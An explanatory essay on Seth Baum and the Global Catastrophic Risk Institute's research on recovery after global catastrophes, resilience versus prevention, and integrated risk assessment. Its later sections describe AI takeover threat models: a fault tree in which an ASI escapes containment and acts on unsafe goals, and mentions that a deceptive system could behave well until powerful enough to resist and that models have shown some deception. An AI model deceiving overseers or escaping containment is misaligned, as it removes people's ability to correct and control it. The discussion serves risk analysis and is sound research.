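# Seth Baum and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute on resilience, recovery and integrated assessment

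## Why recovery matters after a global catastrophe

Global catastrophic risk (GCR) is the risk of an event that severely harms human civilization worldwide, up to and including human extinction. Researchers in the field study threats including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts, supervolcano eruptions and artificial intelligence (AI). Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an independent nonprofit think tank, in 2011. Baum and Barrett (2018) explain the reasoning behind much of GCRI's work in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*. They propose studying all the risks together and judging actions against them by their effect on the long-term course of civilization.

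That long-term course depends partly on what happens to survivors, and the terms for discussing them come largely from ecology and disaster research. Resilience is a system's capacity to withstand a disturbance while staying in the same general state. Adaptation is the survivors' adjustment to whatever conditions a catastrophe leaves. Recovery is the return of civilization to something like its state before the catastrophe. A stable population of subsistence farmers on a mostly empty continent would have adapted without recovering. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) treats artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much more intelligent than humans, as a possible cause of mass destruction and a possible route to a civilization far more capable than the present one.

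### What counts as a global catastrophe

Some researchers define a global catastrophe by its death toll. In 1999, Atkinson required the death of at least a quarter of the human population. In 2008, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković put the minimum somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, or between $1 billion and $1 trillion in damage. Baum and Barrett call these cut-offs arbitrary because they don't reflect any deeper reason for concern.

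Baum and Handoh (2014), in *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms*, look for the point at which civilization changes state. They borrow from research on planetary boundaries, which studies thresholds past which the Earth system shifts into a fundamentally different condition. Nobody knows exactly where those thresholds lie, so researchers draw a boundary at a safe distance from each. Baum and Handoh add a threshold for the human system and attach probabilities to crossing it. They define global catastrophic risk as "the risk of crossing a large and damaging human system threshold" (quoted in Baum, 2018, *Resilience to Global Catastrophe*). Their test case is the phosphorus cycle, whose disruption could greatly harm nature without causing a catastrophe for humanity.

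Under this definition, a very deadly event might not qualify if trade, government and food production kept going, while a less deadly one that brought down all three would. The definition is not yet much use for measurement, because a threshold is much harder to observe than a death toll. Baum concedes that it is difficult to say how severe an event global civilization could endure without collapsing.

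It also differs from "existential risk", the field's other common term, which Bostrom introduced in 2002 for events that would cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Baum and Barrett object that a permanent reduction in potential isn't a loss of existence, and that what matters is how the future actually turns out, whatever its potential was. They also object that Baum and Handoh's definition leaves out long-term effects. They suggest that "permanent catastrophe" might be the most precise term.

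### Why the long run dominates

Their interest in permanence follows from an ethical premise. An actor should choose the action with the highest expected value: take each possible consequence, multiply its value by its probability, and add up the results. Written out, with the notation slightly condensed:

EV(a) = Σ P(c) × ∫∫ U(c,s,t) × D(c,s,t) ds dt

Here *a* is the action, P(c) is the probability of consequence *c*, and U is utility (roughly, welfare) at place *s* and time *t*. D is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which lets some welfare count for less. Baum and Barrett set D to 1 everywhere, so a good life in 500 million years counts as much as one now.

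Many people reject some part of this premise. Baum and colleagues point out that under some ethical theories, what matters is average rather than total welfare, or only the welfare of people who already exist, and that under theories centred on suffering, a growing population could even be bad. They use the view that counts all welfare equally as an illustration, and some of the paper's fourteen authors disagree with it. Someone who discounts the future steeply still has reason to worry about events that could kill billions of people now alive, but the premise puts more weight on the aftermath.

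Maher and Baum (2013), in *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe*, sketched the possible aftermaths as curves of human population over time. Baum and Barrett later redrew them with total welfare on the vertical axis. In the baseline, the status quo, civilization levels off and continues in roughly its present form until the warming Sun makes Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. If humanity goes extinct, the curve drops to zero. If people survive without recovering, a smaller and probably poorer population continues, perhaps until Earth becomes uninhabitable. If they recover, the curve falls and then climbs back to its earlier level. The curve for space colonization runs far above the others, and humanity might reach it without a catastrophe or might reach it late, after recovering from one.

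The loss from a catastrophe is the area between the curve humanity would have followed and the one it does follow. If a civilization recovers and would otherwise only have continued the status quo, the long-term loss is relatively small, though it can include billions of deaths. If the civilization would have colonized space, delay may cause a large loss. Baum and colleagues compare a civilization that grows as 2^t with one that starts *n* units of time later and grows as 2^(t−n). If both eventually reach the same fixed ceiling, such as a carrying capacity, the late starter catches up. If growth stops for both on the same date, the late starter remains smaller by a factor of 2^n. The loss from a thousand-year delay therefore depends on what finally halts growth, which nobody knows.

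### The dispute with Parfit

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because extinction would also prevent everything that later generations would have done. Researchers often cite the passage to argue that extinction risks should be treated as a separate category from other risks.

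Baum and Barrett reply that Parfit assumes the surviving 1% of people would quickly and fully recover. If the survivors never recovered, the long-run loss could be comparable to that of extinction.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that survivors of a catastrophe that kills 99% of people have a 50% chance of recovery. Suppose also that the long-term loss is zero if they recover and L, the long-term loss from extinction, if they don't. Using L slightly overstates the loss without recovery, since the lives of a diminished population still have value. The expected long-term loss is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × L, or half that of extinction. This calculation leaves out the deaths in the catastrophe and the harm from delay. It also assumes that L is finite. Baum and Barrett allow that the value at stake might be infinite, in which case half of L would be no smaller than L.

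The same sum shows when Parfit is right. If the chance of recovery is *p*, the step from peace to the 99% war carries an expected loss of (1−p)L, and the further step to extinction adds pL. The further step is larger whenever *p* is above one half. At 90% it is nine times as large, which surely counts as "much bigger". Parfit therefore needs considerable confidence that recovery will come, but it needn't be certain or quick. Baum has shown that the argument rests on an empirical assumption, but not that the assumption is false.

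Baum and Barrett apply the same reasoning to smaller events. They argue that the right comparison is with the world as it would have been without the event, and that even a proportionately small loss becomes very large if it persists. They therefore reject Bostrom's reason for setting aside the 1918 influenza and the two world wars, which was that these events barely show on a graph of world population. They even say that saving one life for certain might be better than a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction. That could be so, but the claim needs evidence that single deaths change the long-term future, and they describe the comparison as an open question that researchers have largely neglected.

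For large catastrophes, raising the survivors' chance of recovery from 50% to 60% cuts the expected long-term loss by a fifth, even if the catastrophes become no less likely.

### Stressors on isolated survivors

Maher and Baum offer a method for finding ways to raise that chance. The analyst first picks a catastrophe scenario and asks where people would probably survive it and how they would live. Maher and Baum stress that survivors may live in small, isolated communities, cut off from global trade, and would have to rely on what they already have or can make. The analyst then lists the stressors, which are the environmental and social conditions that would strain such a community, and compares them with the community's resilience, because people die where the stressors exceed it. Finally, the analyst looks for preparations, made before any catastrophe, that would weaken a stressor or strengthen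 the community against it.

An asteroid impact, a supervolcano eruption or a nuclear war could fill the upper atmosphere with dust or smoke that blocks sunlight, causing years of lower temperatures and less rain. The main environmental stressor would be the failure of agriculture. A farming village that depends on each year's harvest can't withstand several failed ones, so survivors would need another way to get food. Stockpiles are one option, along with other food sources and purpose-built refuges. A stockpile outside a destroyed city might feed no one. Maher and Baum say stockpiles do the most good in areas likely to have survivors, and they suggest the equatorial Andes and other rural highlands near the equator.

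The social stressors are the breakdown of institutions and the loss of social memory, or what a society knows how to do. Maher and Baum propose countering these with knowledge banks, which are schools or libraries built to outlast a catastrophe. Food keeps people alive through the dark years, while stored knowledge matters more for what later generations can build.

The method's central comparison is a matter of judgement. Maher and Baum call their analysis preliminary, and it yields a list of candidate preparations rather than a probability that a given community would survive. GCRI argues for treating the aftermath as a single topic because it could look similar after many different catastrophes. That seems right for social stressors, but physical conditions vary more. As Baum and colleagues note, a pandemic leaves buildings and machines standing, while a nuclear war is likely to destroy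 cities in the targeted countries. A library would help after either, but a food store would matter far more after a nuclear war.

### Would survivors recover?

The evidence on survival is fairly encouraging. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez considered whether three catastrophes would lead to extinction within about a generation. Rodriguez judged extinction exceedingly unlikely if 50% of people died but infrastructure and climate stayed intact, very unlikely if 90% died with heavy damage and something like a nuclear winter, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, leaving about 800,000 people. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

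Much of this optimism comes from the number of separate groups that would all have to die out. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people lived in 80 groups of 100,000, the chance would rise to 45%, although groups that large seem unlikely to be so fragile. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because a darkened sky would affect every group at once, and Rodriguez acknowledges that correlated fates would make the true risk higher. The reply is that even a nuclear winter would harm some regions less than others.

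Baum and colleagues reach a similar view of survival by a different argument. Estimates of the minimum viable population, the smallest isolated group likely to last for many generations, range from 150 to 40,000 people, and bands of perhaps 70 may have first settled the Americas and Polynesia. Only people close enough to one another to have children together count towards this minimum, so a thousand survivors in scattered bunkers may contribute little. A group just large enough to avoid inbreeding could still be wiped out by disease or a natural disaster generations later. Even so, they find it persuasive that extinction is difficult to bring about without one decisive blow.

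None of this settles the argument with Parfit, whose hypothetical war kills 99% of people but would leave tens of millions alive. Rodriguez says the analysis does not cover the chance of indefinite technological stagnation. Baum and colleagues treat that possibility most fully, and they split recovery into two stages.

The first step in recovery is agriculture, and Baum and his colleagues are hopeful about it. They see a substantial probability that survivors would never lose it and only a small probability that they would lose it permanently. The first generations would remember farming and might still have modern crop varieties, which yield far more than anything early farmers had. But they could also inherit damaged soil, depleted phosphorus and a hotter climate. If they did not establish farming early, their descendants might wait a very long time for it. Farming arose in the present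 interglacial, a type of warm period that occurs about every 100,000 years and lasts about 15,000. Humans of similar mental ability lived through two earlier interglacials without inventing farming, so Baum and his colleagues start from a rough estimate that one interglacial in three is suitable for it. They acknowledge that three cases are too few for a reliable conclusion.

Industry would be harder to recover than farming. It arose only once, in Britain, and historians attribute it to some mix of expensive labour, cheap energy, available capital, scientific culture and favourable institutions. China, Greece, India and Rome all had advanced farming societies with large trading networks but never industrialized. The most accessible fossil fuels and ores would also be gone. But rivers and wind would still supply power, ruined cities would hold a great deal of refined metal, and survivors would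 know from the ruins that industry is possible. Baum and colleagues roughly estimate that a farming society that had lost industry would be about as likely to regain it as never to regain it.

The illustrative 50% is therefore close to their own estimate, at least for a catastrophe that destroys industry but spares farming. If survivors had to regain both, the odds would be somewhat worse. But they drew the curves by hand to emphasize how tentative the curves are. The single case of Britain is also weaker evidence than it looks because, according to a footnote in the paper, industry may have spread so fast that no other society had time to invent it independently.

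Jehn (2024) found that most population declines in early societies took between 100 and 500 years to reverse. Jehn treats this as a rough proxy for the time a society needs to return to a higher level of organization, and as a sign that recovery could be fairly quick in the early stages of civilization. Five centuries is a tiny fraction of a billion years. But these were regional declines in societies that had never had industry, so they are better evidence about regaining agriculture than about regaining power stations. On the present evidence, Baum is right that nobody has justified assuming a full recovery, though there is no better support for assuming that civilization would not fully recover.

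### Whether researchers still neglect recovery

In 2013 Maher and Baum wrote that most work on global catastrophes focused on prevention and neglected survivors. Baum made the same complaint in 2018 and suggested that scholars in the field tend to come from disciplines where resilience is not a prominent idea.

The field was tiny when Maher and Baum wrote. In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues counted about 10 documents mentioning global catastrophic or existential risk for 2010 and more than 150 for 2023. They sorted the literature into ten clusters by comparing reference lists. The cluster on global resilience and food security begins in 2015, and a paper by Baum and others is among its founding works. This cluster covers food production without normal sunlight, the loss of electrical grids and the use of islands as refuges. The broad version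 of the 2013 claim is therefore out of date, because researchers now pay attention to keeping survivors fed, even if a small group of authors writes most of the papers.

Jehn and colleagues found no cluster of research on recovery in the stricter sense of rebuilding an industrial civilization. They also found few explicit links between the literature they reviewed and research on societal collapse, where one might expect to find work on recovery. A 2023 book chapter by Haydn Belfield has "recovery" in its title, but its references barely overlap with those of the rest of the field. The review did not count studies of recovery specifically, and its database excludes forum posts such as Rodriguez's, so some of the gap may be due to where people publish.

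## When resilience helps and when prevention is needed

Money spent on helping survivors can't also go towards preventing the catastrophe. Risk analysts usually approach that choice by estimating an event's probability and severity, then looking for ways to reduce either. Researchers who favour resilience start from whatever needs protecting, such as a city or a food system, and ask how it could cope with a shock. Some of them think their approach works better when nobody understands the threat well. Baum thinks the two approaches work about equally well, but that resilience would help little against some threats.

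### Preparing without a forecast

In *Integrating Risk and Resilience Approaches to Catastrophe Management in Engineering Systems* (2013), Park, Seager and colleagues link renewed interest in resilience to disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Baum credits them with arguing that resilience suits highly uncertain threats. A household that stores food, water and medicine will be better off in a flood, a blackout or an epidemic, without having to predict which will come.

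Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, extends the argument to human extinction. Jebari is concerned with "black swans", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for rare, high-impact events that nobody expects, and borrows two rules from engineering. The first is to use a safety factor. If calculations show that a bridge can hold 100 tons, engineers might allow only 50, or even 10, in case they have missed something. The second is to add safety barriers, each ideally able to stop a threat if the others fail. A medieval fortress, for example, had a moat, high walls and soldiers with boiling oil. Humanity's large, scattered population already works as a safety factor, and Jebari proposes sealed refuges as a barrier.

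Baum's disagreement with this school is limited, since Park and colleagues themselves call resilience analysis complementary to risk analysis. Baum thinks planners can treat resilience as one way of reducing risk, because it lowers the severity of an event. They can then compare it with prevention by how much each would lower the total expected loss (probability times severity, summed over all threats). Suppose a food programme would cut the severity of every catastrophe by 10%, while a treaty that costs the same would halve the probability of just one. The food programme does more good unless that one catastrophe accounts for over a fifth of the total expected loss. Planners therefore need no forecast to know that the food programme would help, but they need at least a rough one to know whether it is the best use of the money. Baum argues that risk analysis can work with such rough numbers.

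### Four kinds of poorly understood threat

Baum (2015) makes this argument most fully in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*. Other scholars have preferred resilience for the four kinds of threat listed in the title. Baum tests that preference on Venice during the Black Death, superintelligent AI, and extraterrestrials much more powerful than humanity.

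Baum argues that neither approach works against a completely unknown threat, because nobody can analyse something about which there is no information. Such threats are rare. The Venetians did not know that a bacterium caused plague, but they knew that something was spreading disease, and they could act on that. Venice is a fairly easy test, though, because plague was already familiar there. The city's first permanent quarantine hospital dates from 1423, according to *Quarantine as filter*, decades after plague swept Italy in the epidemic of 1347–1352. Baum also gives resilience too little credit. Planners who know nothing about the next threat still know that people need food and water, and they can prepare to supply both, which fails only if the threat is one that food and water can't help with.

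Baum answers similarly on unquantifiable threats, arguing that some rough quantity is nearly always available. The Venetians had no modern epidemiology, but they could see that plague was killing many people. For AI and hostile extraterrestrials, he offers only a ranking, with AI more probable because people are actively working on it. This ranking could help a government decide which danger to study first, but it is far from the estimates the government would need to divide a budget.

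Systemic threats affect several parts of a system, or several systems, at once. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, argues that resilience is a more useful basis for handling them than traditional risk management, because a disruption can cascade in ways that are hard to predict. Baum replies that analysts who look at one component at a time are doing risk analysis badly, and that some resilience analysts make the same mistake. He counts Venice's quarantine of incoming ships as both risk management and resilience management. It made an outbreak in the city less likely and helped the city keep working while plague circulated elsewhere. If one measure can belong to both approaches, part of the dispute is about labels, but planners still have to decide whether to reduce the probability of a disruption or its severity.

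Analysts of both kinds sometimes ignore unlikely catastrophes, and Baum again blames how they apply their methods rather than the methods themselves. He gives a good counterexample, the Spaceguard Survey, which the US Congress and NASA set up in the 1990s to look for large asteroids and comets even though the chance of a collision was only about one in 500,000 per year.

Baum does not treat resilience and prevention as equals when the threat is AI or extraterrestrials. He argues that humanity could do little to make itself more resilient to something vastly more powerful than itself, so reducing the probability of the catastrophe may achieve more. Unlike a volcano, a hostile and more capable agent could seek out survivors and find their food stores and refuges. Preparation would then not make the catastrophe less severe, and people could only try to make it less likely. That may still be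 hard. People can decide whether and how to build superintelligent AI, but they can't control whether powerful extraterrestrials exist. The argument also applies only when the gap in power is very large. If an AI system were only somewhat more capable than its opponents, secure power supplies and backup communications might make a difference.

### Feeding people without a normal harvest

Most other catastrophes leave survivors whom preparation could help, and the most detailed example is food. Other regions can send aid after a local disaster, but after a global one there may be no region with food to spare. Baum cites research on a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan in which smoke from burning cities cuts yields of major crops by 10 to 50%.

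Baum, Denkenberger and colleagues (2015), in *Resilience to Global Food Supply Catastrophes*, recommend relying first on whatever farming still works, then on foods made without sunlight, and on stockpiles last. The simplest step is for people to eat the crops they now feed to livestock. This could provide enough calories for four billion people in normal conditions, but for far fewer after a catastrophe, because those harvests would shrink too.

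If all farming stopped, existing food stockpiles could feed everyone for an estimated 4 to 7 months, according to 2014 research that Baum cites. If harvests halved and people ate as much as before, the stockpiles would fill the gap for 8 to 14 months. If harvests fell by 10%, the stockpiles would fill the gap for roughly three to six years, provided that people could move the food to where it was needed. Larger stockpiles are expensive, and building them takes food off the market before anything has gone wrong.

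Foods made without sunlight avoid that cost. Producers could get the energy from natural gas, or from trees and other biomass. In principle this could work for a catastrophe of any size, but producers would have to expand quickly afterward, and people might not want to eat the food. The options also vary by place. Northern Maine has many trees and few people, so it might be able to live off its forests, but the Dallas metropolitan area could not.

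Newer studies put more weight on trade. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) found that a sudden loss of sunlight could cut food imports by 50–100% in many countries. In *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) modelled a nuclear winter with 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere. They see trade as part of the remedy, as their title indicates, but the catastrophe could also stop trade. These studies are not fully independent of the earlier work, since David Denkenberger of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters co-wrote all three papers.

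Baum and colleagues think it would be unwise to maximize the resilience of the food supply, because that would take resources from other goals, including prevention.

### Refuges

Refuges have the narrower aim of keeping enough people alive to repopulate the world. Estimates of this minimum viable population range from 150 to 40,000 people, and the number chosen has a large effect on the cost.

Jebari proposes underground shelters for about 150 people each, a number based on how many stable relationships one person can maintain. Jebari bases a rough price on the Ohio-class submarine, which has a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion, but allows that a shelter might cost ten times as much. One shelter would satisfy the lowest estimate of the minimum population, while the highest would require 267. Those would cost over $530 billion even at the submarine's price, and their occupants would have to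 find one another afterwards. Jebari assumes a minimum of only 80 people and would store frozen fertilized eggs to add genetic variety.

People would have to live in these shelters all the time, in crews that changed every year or so. Otherwise someone fleeing a slow-acting engineered microbe might carry it inside. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) set an even stricter ideal of complete independence from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. But an underground refuge would overheat unless its builders found a way to shed waste heat into the surrounding rock, groundwater or ice.

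Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, doubts that refuges would often matter. A refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they then help civilization recover in a way that nobody outside could. Earthquakes do too little damage for a refuge to matter, while runaway AI or alien invaders would be so powerful that they could probably destroy any survivors. Baum makes the same two exceptions. For catastrophes between these extremes, submarines, government bunkers and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already partly serve as refuges.

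Beckstead found only two proposed scenarios in which people in refuges might plausibly be the sole survivors, and thinks even these are doubtful. One is a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and the other is an attack with cobalt bombs, hypothetical nuclear weapons that would leave long-lasting radiation. Refuges might do more good after a famine or a social collapse, by keeping a well-supplied group isolated and organized, but Beckstead suspects that spending on biosecurity, nuclear security or emergency food production would achieve more.

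Jebari could reply that refuges are meant for disasters nobody has thought of. Beckstead answers that if refuges would help little in the disasters people have imagined, they would probably help little in the others. That is a sensible starting assumption, but the list of imagined disasters is short, and unforeseen disasters may not resemble the ones on it.

A refuge may not have to be a bunker. Baum and the geographer Vanessa Adams studied China and Western Australia during the first two years of COVID-19, and treated both as successful refuges. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022), their analysis suggests that a refuge may not need to be geographically isolated or in an exotic location. The analysis is good evidence that governments can shield large populations from a disease for a while, but weaker evidence about a disaster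 that destroys the outside world, because most of that world kept running during COVID-19.

### Does preparing to survive weaken prevention?

People who expect to survive a catastrophe may try less hard to prevent it, an effect known as moral hazard. During the Cold War, critics of civil defence feared that countries with good shelters would try to fight and win a nuclear war instead of deterring one. The IRGC's *Resource guide on resilience (vol. 2)* (2018), which includes Baum's chapter on resilience, lists the related concern that work on resilience could distract from the need to discourage risky behaviour.

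Baum thinks the effect is probably small for global catastrophes, because most people find the prospect so horrible that they see prevention as the only sensible policy. That might also explain why resilience gets so little attention, though the neglect is weak evidence about public attitudes, since it may only reflect researchers' academic backgrounds. But Baum also sees a danger, since confidence in recovery can lead people to underrate catastrophes short of extinction. He thinks Parfit's argument about the two wars is an extreme case of this. He says nobody has studied the matter rigorously and no definite conclusion is possible yet.

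In the civil defence example, governments could choose whether to fight. People don't cause volcanic eruptions, so storing food can hardly make them more likely. If moral hazard is a problem, it should be worst for dangers that people create on purpose, such as nuclear war and advanced AI.

### Resilience as AI policy

For AI, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend almost the reverse of what Baum recommends. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that AI policy should centre on resilience. They mainly criticize nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI.

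The difference is partly in how they define resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor include both measures that limit the damage from harm and measures that make harm less likely after a shock, such as the theft of an AI model. Their list includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press. Baum would class some of these as reducing the probability of harm.

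Their case is largely about misuse. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a criminal, so they put more trust in spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff than in restrictions on the model. Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, compares AI with the early internet, when worms caused billions of dollars of damage and defenders responded with better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. They also argue that restrictions on AI gain only a few months, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. They concede that governments have invested too little in resilience, which requires many agencies and legislators to work together.

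In all these examples, society still functions after the attack, so someone can notice the worm, write a patch and install it. After a takeover catastrophe, in which an AI system gains control of the world and uses it to disastrous effect, nobody may be able to do that. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a takeover would happen, and they expect the same defences that stop human attackers to help stop a misaligned AI system, one that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They do not argue that resilience would work after a takeover.

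They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the question. They argue that organizations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. But a deceptive system could behave well until it had enough power to stop. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internals. Baum starts from an AI system that is already vastly more powerful than humanity, so he and they mainly disagree about how likely such a system is.

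People agree more about less powerful systems. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and the creators of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent. Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", or very capable general AI, arrives. Baum's exception doesn't cover misuse of these less powerful systems. If criminals used AI to start a pandemic, survivors would need food and refuges, as after any other pandemic.

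The conflict is sharpest over measures that spread AI capabilities widely, such as the open release of models. Narayanan and Kapoor think these measures would strengthen society's defences against misuse, but admit they might also make a superintelligent system harder to control. They reject using probabilities to settle the question, because there are no similar past events to count and experts' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They advise pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

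That advice works only if a warning comes in time and the policy is reversible. As they note, nobody can control the spread of a model after its open release. They fairly reply that restrictions can fail suddenly too. A leak or a cheaper training method could put powerful AI in many hands at once, and a society that had relied on restrictions alone would be badly prepared. This is a strong reason to build other defences early, but a government can do that without encouraging the release of models it could never recall.

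## Integrated assessment and the place of AI among other risks

A government deciding whether to fund food stores, nuclear arms control or safeguards on AI needs a way to compare them. For this purpose, Baum and Barrett propose an integrated assessment, which would study all the global catastrophic risks together. It would identify the risks and the actions that could reduce them, and estimate how large each risk is and how much each action would help.

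To compare actions, they use a measure of cost-effectiveness:

ECE(a) = X × (P₀ − P(a)) / C(a)

Here P₀ is the probability of a global catastrophe without action *a*, P(a) is the probability with it, C(a) is the cost of the action, and X is the severity of a global catastrophe. Nobody can estimate X reliably. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett 2017), on which the formula is based, reports published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe that range from $10 billion to infinity. But X is the same for every action, so it cancels out when an analyst compares two of them. This may not work if X is infinite, because infinity divided by infinity has no definite value, a problem Baum and Barrett mention but do not resolve.

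### Choosing a set of actions

Ranking actions by cost-effectiveness can lead to a bad choice when money is limited. Suppose a funder has a budget of 10 units. Action A costs 6 and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.66 percentage points. Actions B and C cost 5 each and lower it by 0.5 points each. A is the most cost-effective, at 0.11 points per unit against 0.10 for the others, but buying A leaves only 4 units, too little for B or C. Buying B and C together uses the whole budget and lowers the probability by 1 point.

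That holds only if the effects of B and C add up. If both were food programmes that would feed many of the same people, they might together lower the probability by only 0.6 points, and A would be the better choice. Baum and Barrett therefore want analysts to assess suites of actions rather than score each action separately. They compare the task to the knapsack problem in mathematics, in which a traveller looks for the most valuable set of items that will fit in one bag.

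The costs and the list of options should come partly from stakeholders, meaning the officials, citizens, business leaders and engineers whose decisions affect the risks. If a ministry has no legal power to carry out an action, the analyst drops it. If the ministry could act but is reluctant, the analyst adds the effort of persuading it to the action's cost. In the example, adding one unit of persuasion to the cost of C would put B and C together over the budget, and the funder would have to settle for A.

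Barrett devised the approach mainly to work out how much to spend on research before acting. Suppose the best option known so far lowers the probability by 0.5 points at a cost of 5, and research would reveal another that lowers it by 1 point at the same cost. The funder could spend up to 5 on the research and do no worse, since 1 point for 10 is the same rate as 0.5 points for 5. This is an upper limit, because real research rarely removes all the uncertainty.

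### Giving credit for recovery

Assigning the same loss, X, to every catastrophe fits poorly with Baum and Barrett's reply to Parfit that the loss depends heavily on whether survivors recover. A library that helped survivors rebuild industry would score zero because it wouldn't change the probability of catastrophe. They acknowledge that X ignores differences in severity, but they don't work out an alternative.

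Barrett counts an event as a global catastrophe only if its consequences pass a threshold, so the formula accounts for preparation that keeps them below it. A food stockpile that did this for a volcanic eruption, for example, would lower the probability of catastrophe. But the formula doesn't properly account for measures that help only after civilization has crossed the threshold.

One fix is to score actions by how much they lower the probability of permanent collapse. This is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the probability that survivors fail to recover. If those are 1% and 50%, the probability of permanent collapse is 0.5%. Lowering either the chance of non-recovery to 40% or the chance of catastrophe to 0.8% would reduce it to 0.4%. If both cost the same, prevention would still be better because it also spares the people who would die in the catastrophe, but the library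 now has a score that an analyst can compare with those of other actions.

### How risks and remedies interact

Many actions reduce more than one risk, which Baum and Barrett call a risk-risk synergy. Clean energy and diets with less meat reduce both climate change and biodiversity loss. Better relations between rival states make nuclear and biological war less likely. Resilience helps with the widest range of risks, because spare capacity in supply chains would help after almost any disaster that closed factories or ports. Some resilience measures are narrower. Hardening an electric grid against solar storms and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon, for example, wouldn't help in a pandemic. Synergies also make analysis easier, because if one action reduces two risks, it matters less which risk is larger.

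One catastrophe can also set off another. On his home page, Baum (2026) describes a 2013 paper called *Double catastrophe*, in which a nuclear war or pandemic triggers a second disaster through geoengineering. In this scenario, people cool the planet by putting particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. The particles fall out within a few years, so people have to keep replacing them. If society collapsed and the replacement stopped, the warming that the particles had masked would return quickly and hit people already struggling to survive. An analyst who studied pandemics and geoengineering separately would miss this interaction.

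A risk-risk tradeoff is harder to judge, because an action that reduces one risk increases another. Nuclear explosives might deflect an asteroid, for instance, but a programme to build them might make war more likely. Baum and Barrett's main example is the decision to launch an artificial superintelligence. An ASI with unsafe goals could cause a catastrophe, while one with safe goals might prevent many others. If people kept an ASI contained, the result would depend on who controlled it and how they used it.

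A example with invented numbers shows how much the case for launching an ASI depends on the estimates. Suppose that a launch carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and that a safe ASI would remove every other risk. If all catastrophes are equally bad, launching lowers the total risk only if the other risks add up to more than 10%. But people might recover from a nuclear war or a pandemic, and they probably couldn't recover from a hostile ASI. If survivors would recover from half of the other catastrophes, those risks would have to add up to more than 20% for a launch to make permanent collapse less likely.

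People could also delay the launch. If the other risks came to 0.1% a year, waiting ten years would add about one percentage point of risk. The delay would be worthwhile if ten years of safety research reduced the risk from the launch by more than that. This assumes that nobody else launches first, which a developer in a race may not believe.

### The conditions for a takeover

The number that matters most in this dilemma is the chance that an ASI would cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum broke the question into parts in a 2017 paper, using a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show which conditions must combine to produce a failure. They considered one route to ASI, in which a "seed AI" builds a more intelligent AI, which builds a still more intelligent one, and so on. The tree has two branches, and a catastrophe requires both:

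- **The ASI gains the capacity for takeover.** ASI has to be physically possible, and somebody has to create a seed AI that starts improving itself. Containment then has to fail, which means that people neither stop the process before it produces an ASI nor stop the ASI from gaining the capacity to take over.
- **The ASI uses that capacity in a catastrophic way.** People have to fail to give it safe goals, and it has to fail to adopt safe goals by itself. Finally, nothing deters it. In 2018 Baum and Barrett divided the possible deterrents into humans, another AI and anything else.

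The catastrophe happens only if all six main conditions hold, so preventing any one of them would prevent it. Moderate disagreements about the conditions also multiply. Someone who gives each condition a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at a 53% chance of catastrophe, while someone who gives each a 50% chance arrives at 1.6%, which is 34 times lower.

Baum and Barrett accept that the model's numbers will often be uncertain, and see much of its value in making people lay out their assumptions. According to a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute newsletter, they and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later used it to examine a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. That seems a better use for the model than producing a single probability, because it can help identify which condition two people disagree about, even if it can't establish who is right.

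### Language models and the risk of takeover

When Barrett and Baum built the tree, no existing AI system seemed close enough to takeover to examine. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changed that. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) compared what these models could do with what a takeover might require. The paper appeared online in July 2024 and in print in 2025, and most of its evidence concerns GPT-4 and earlier models.

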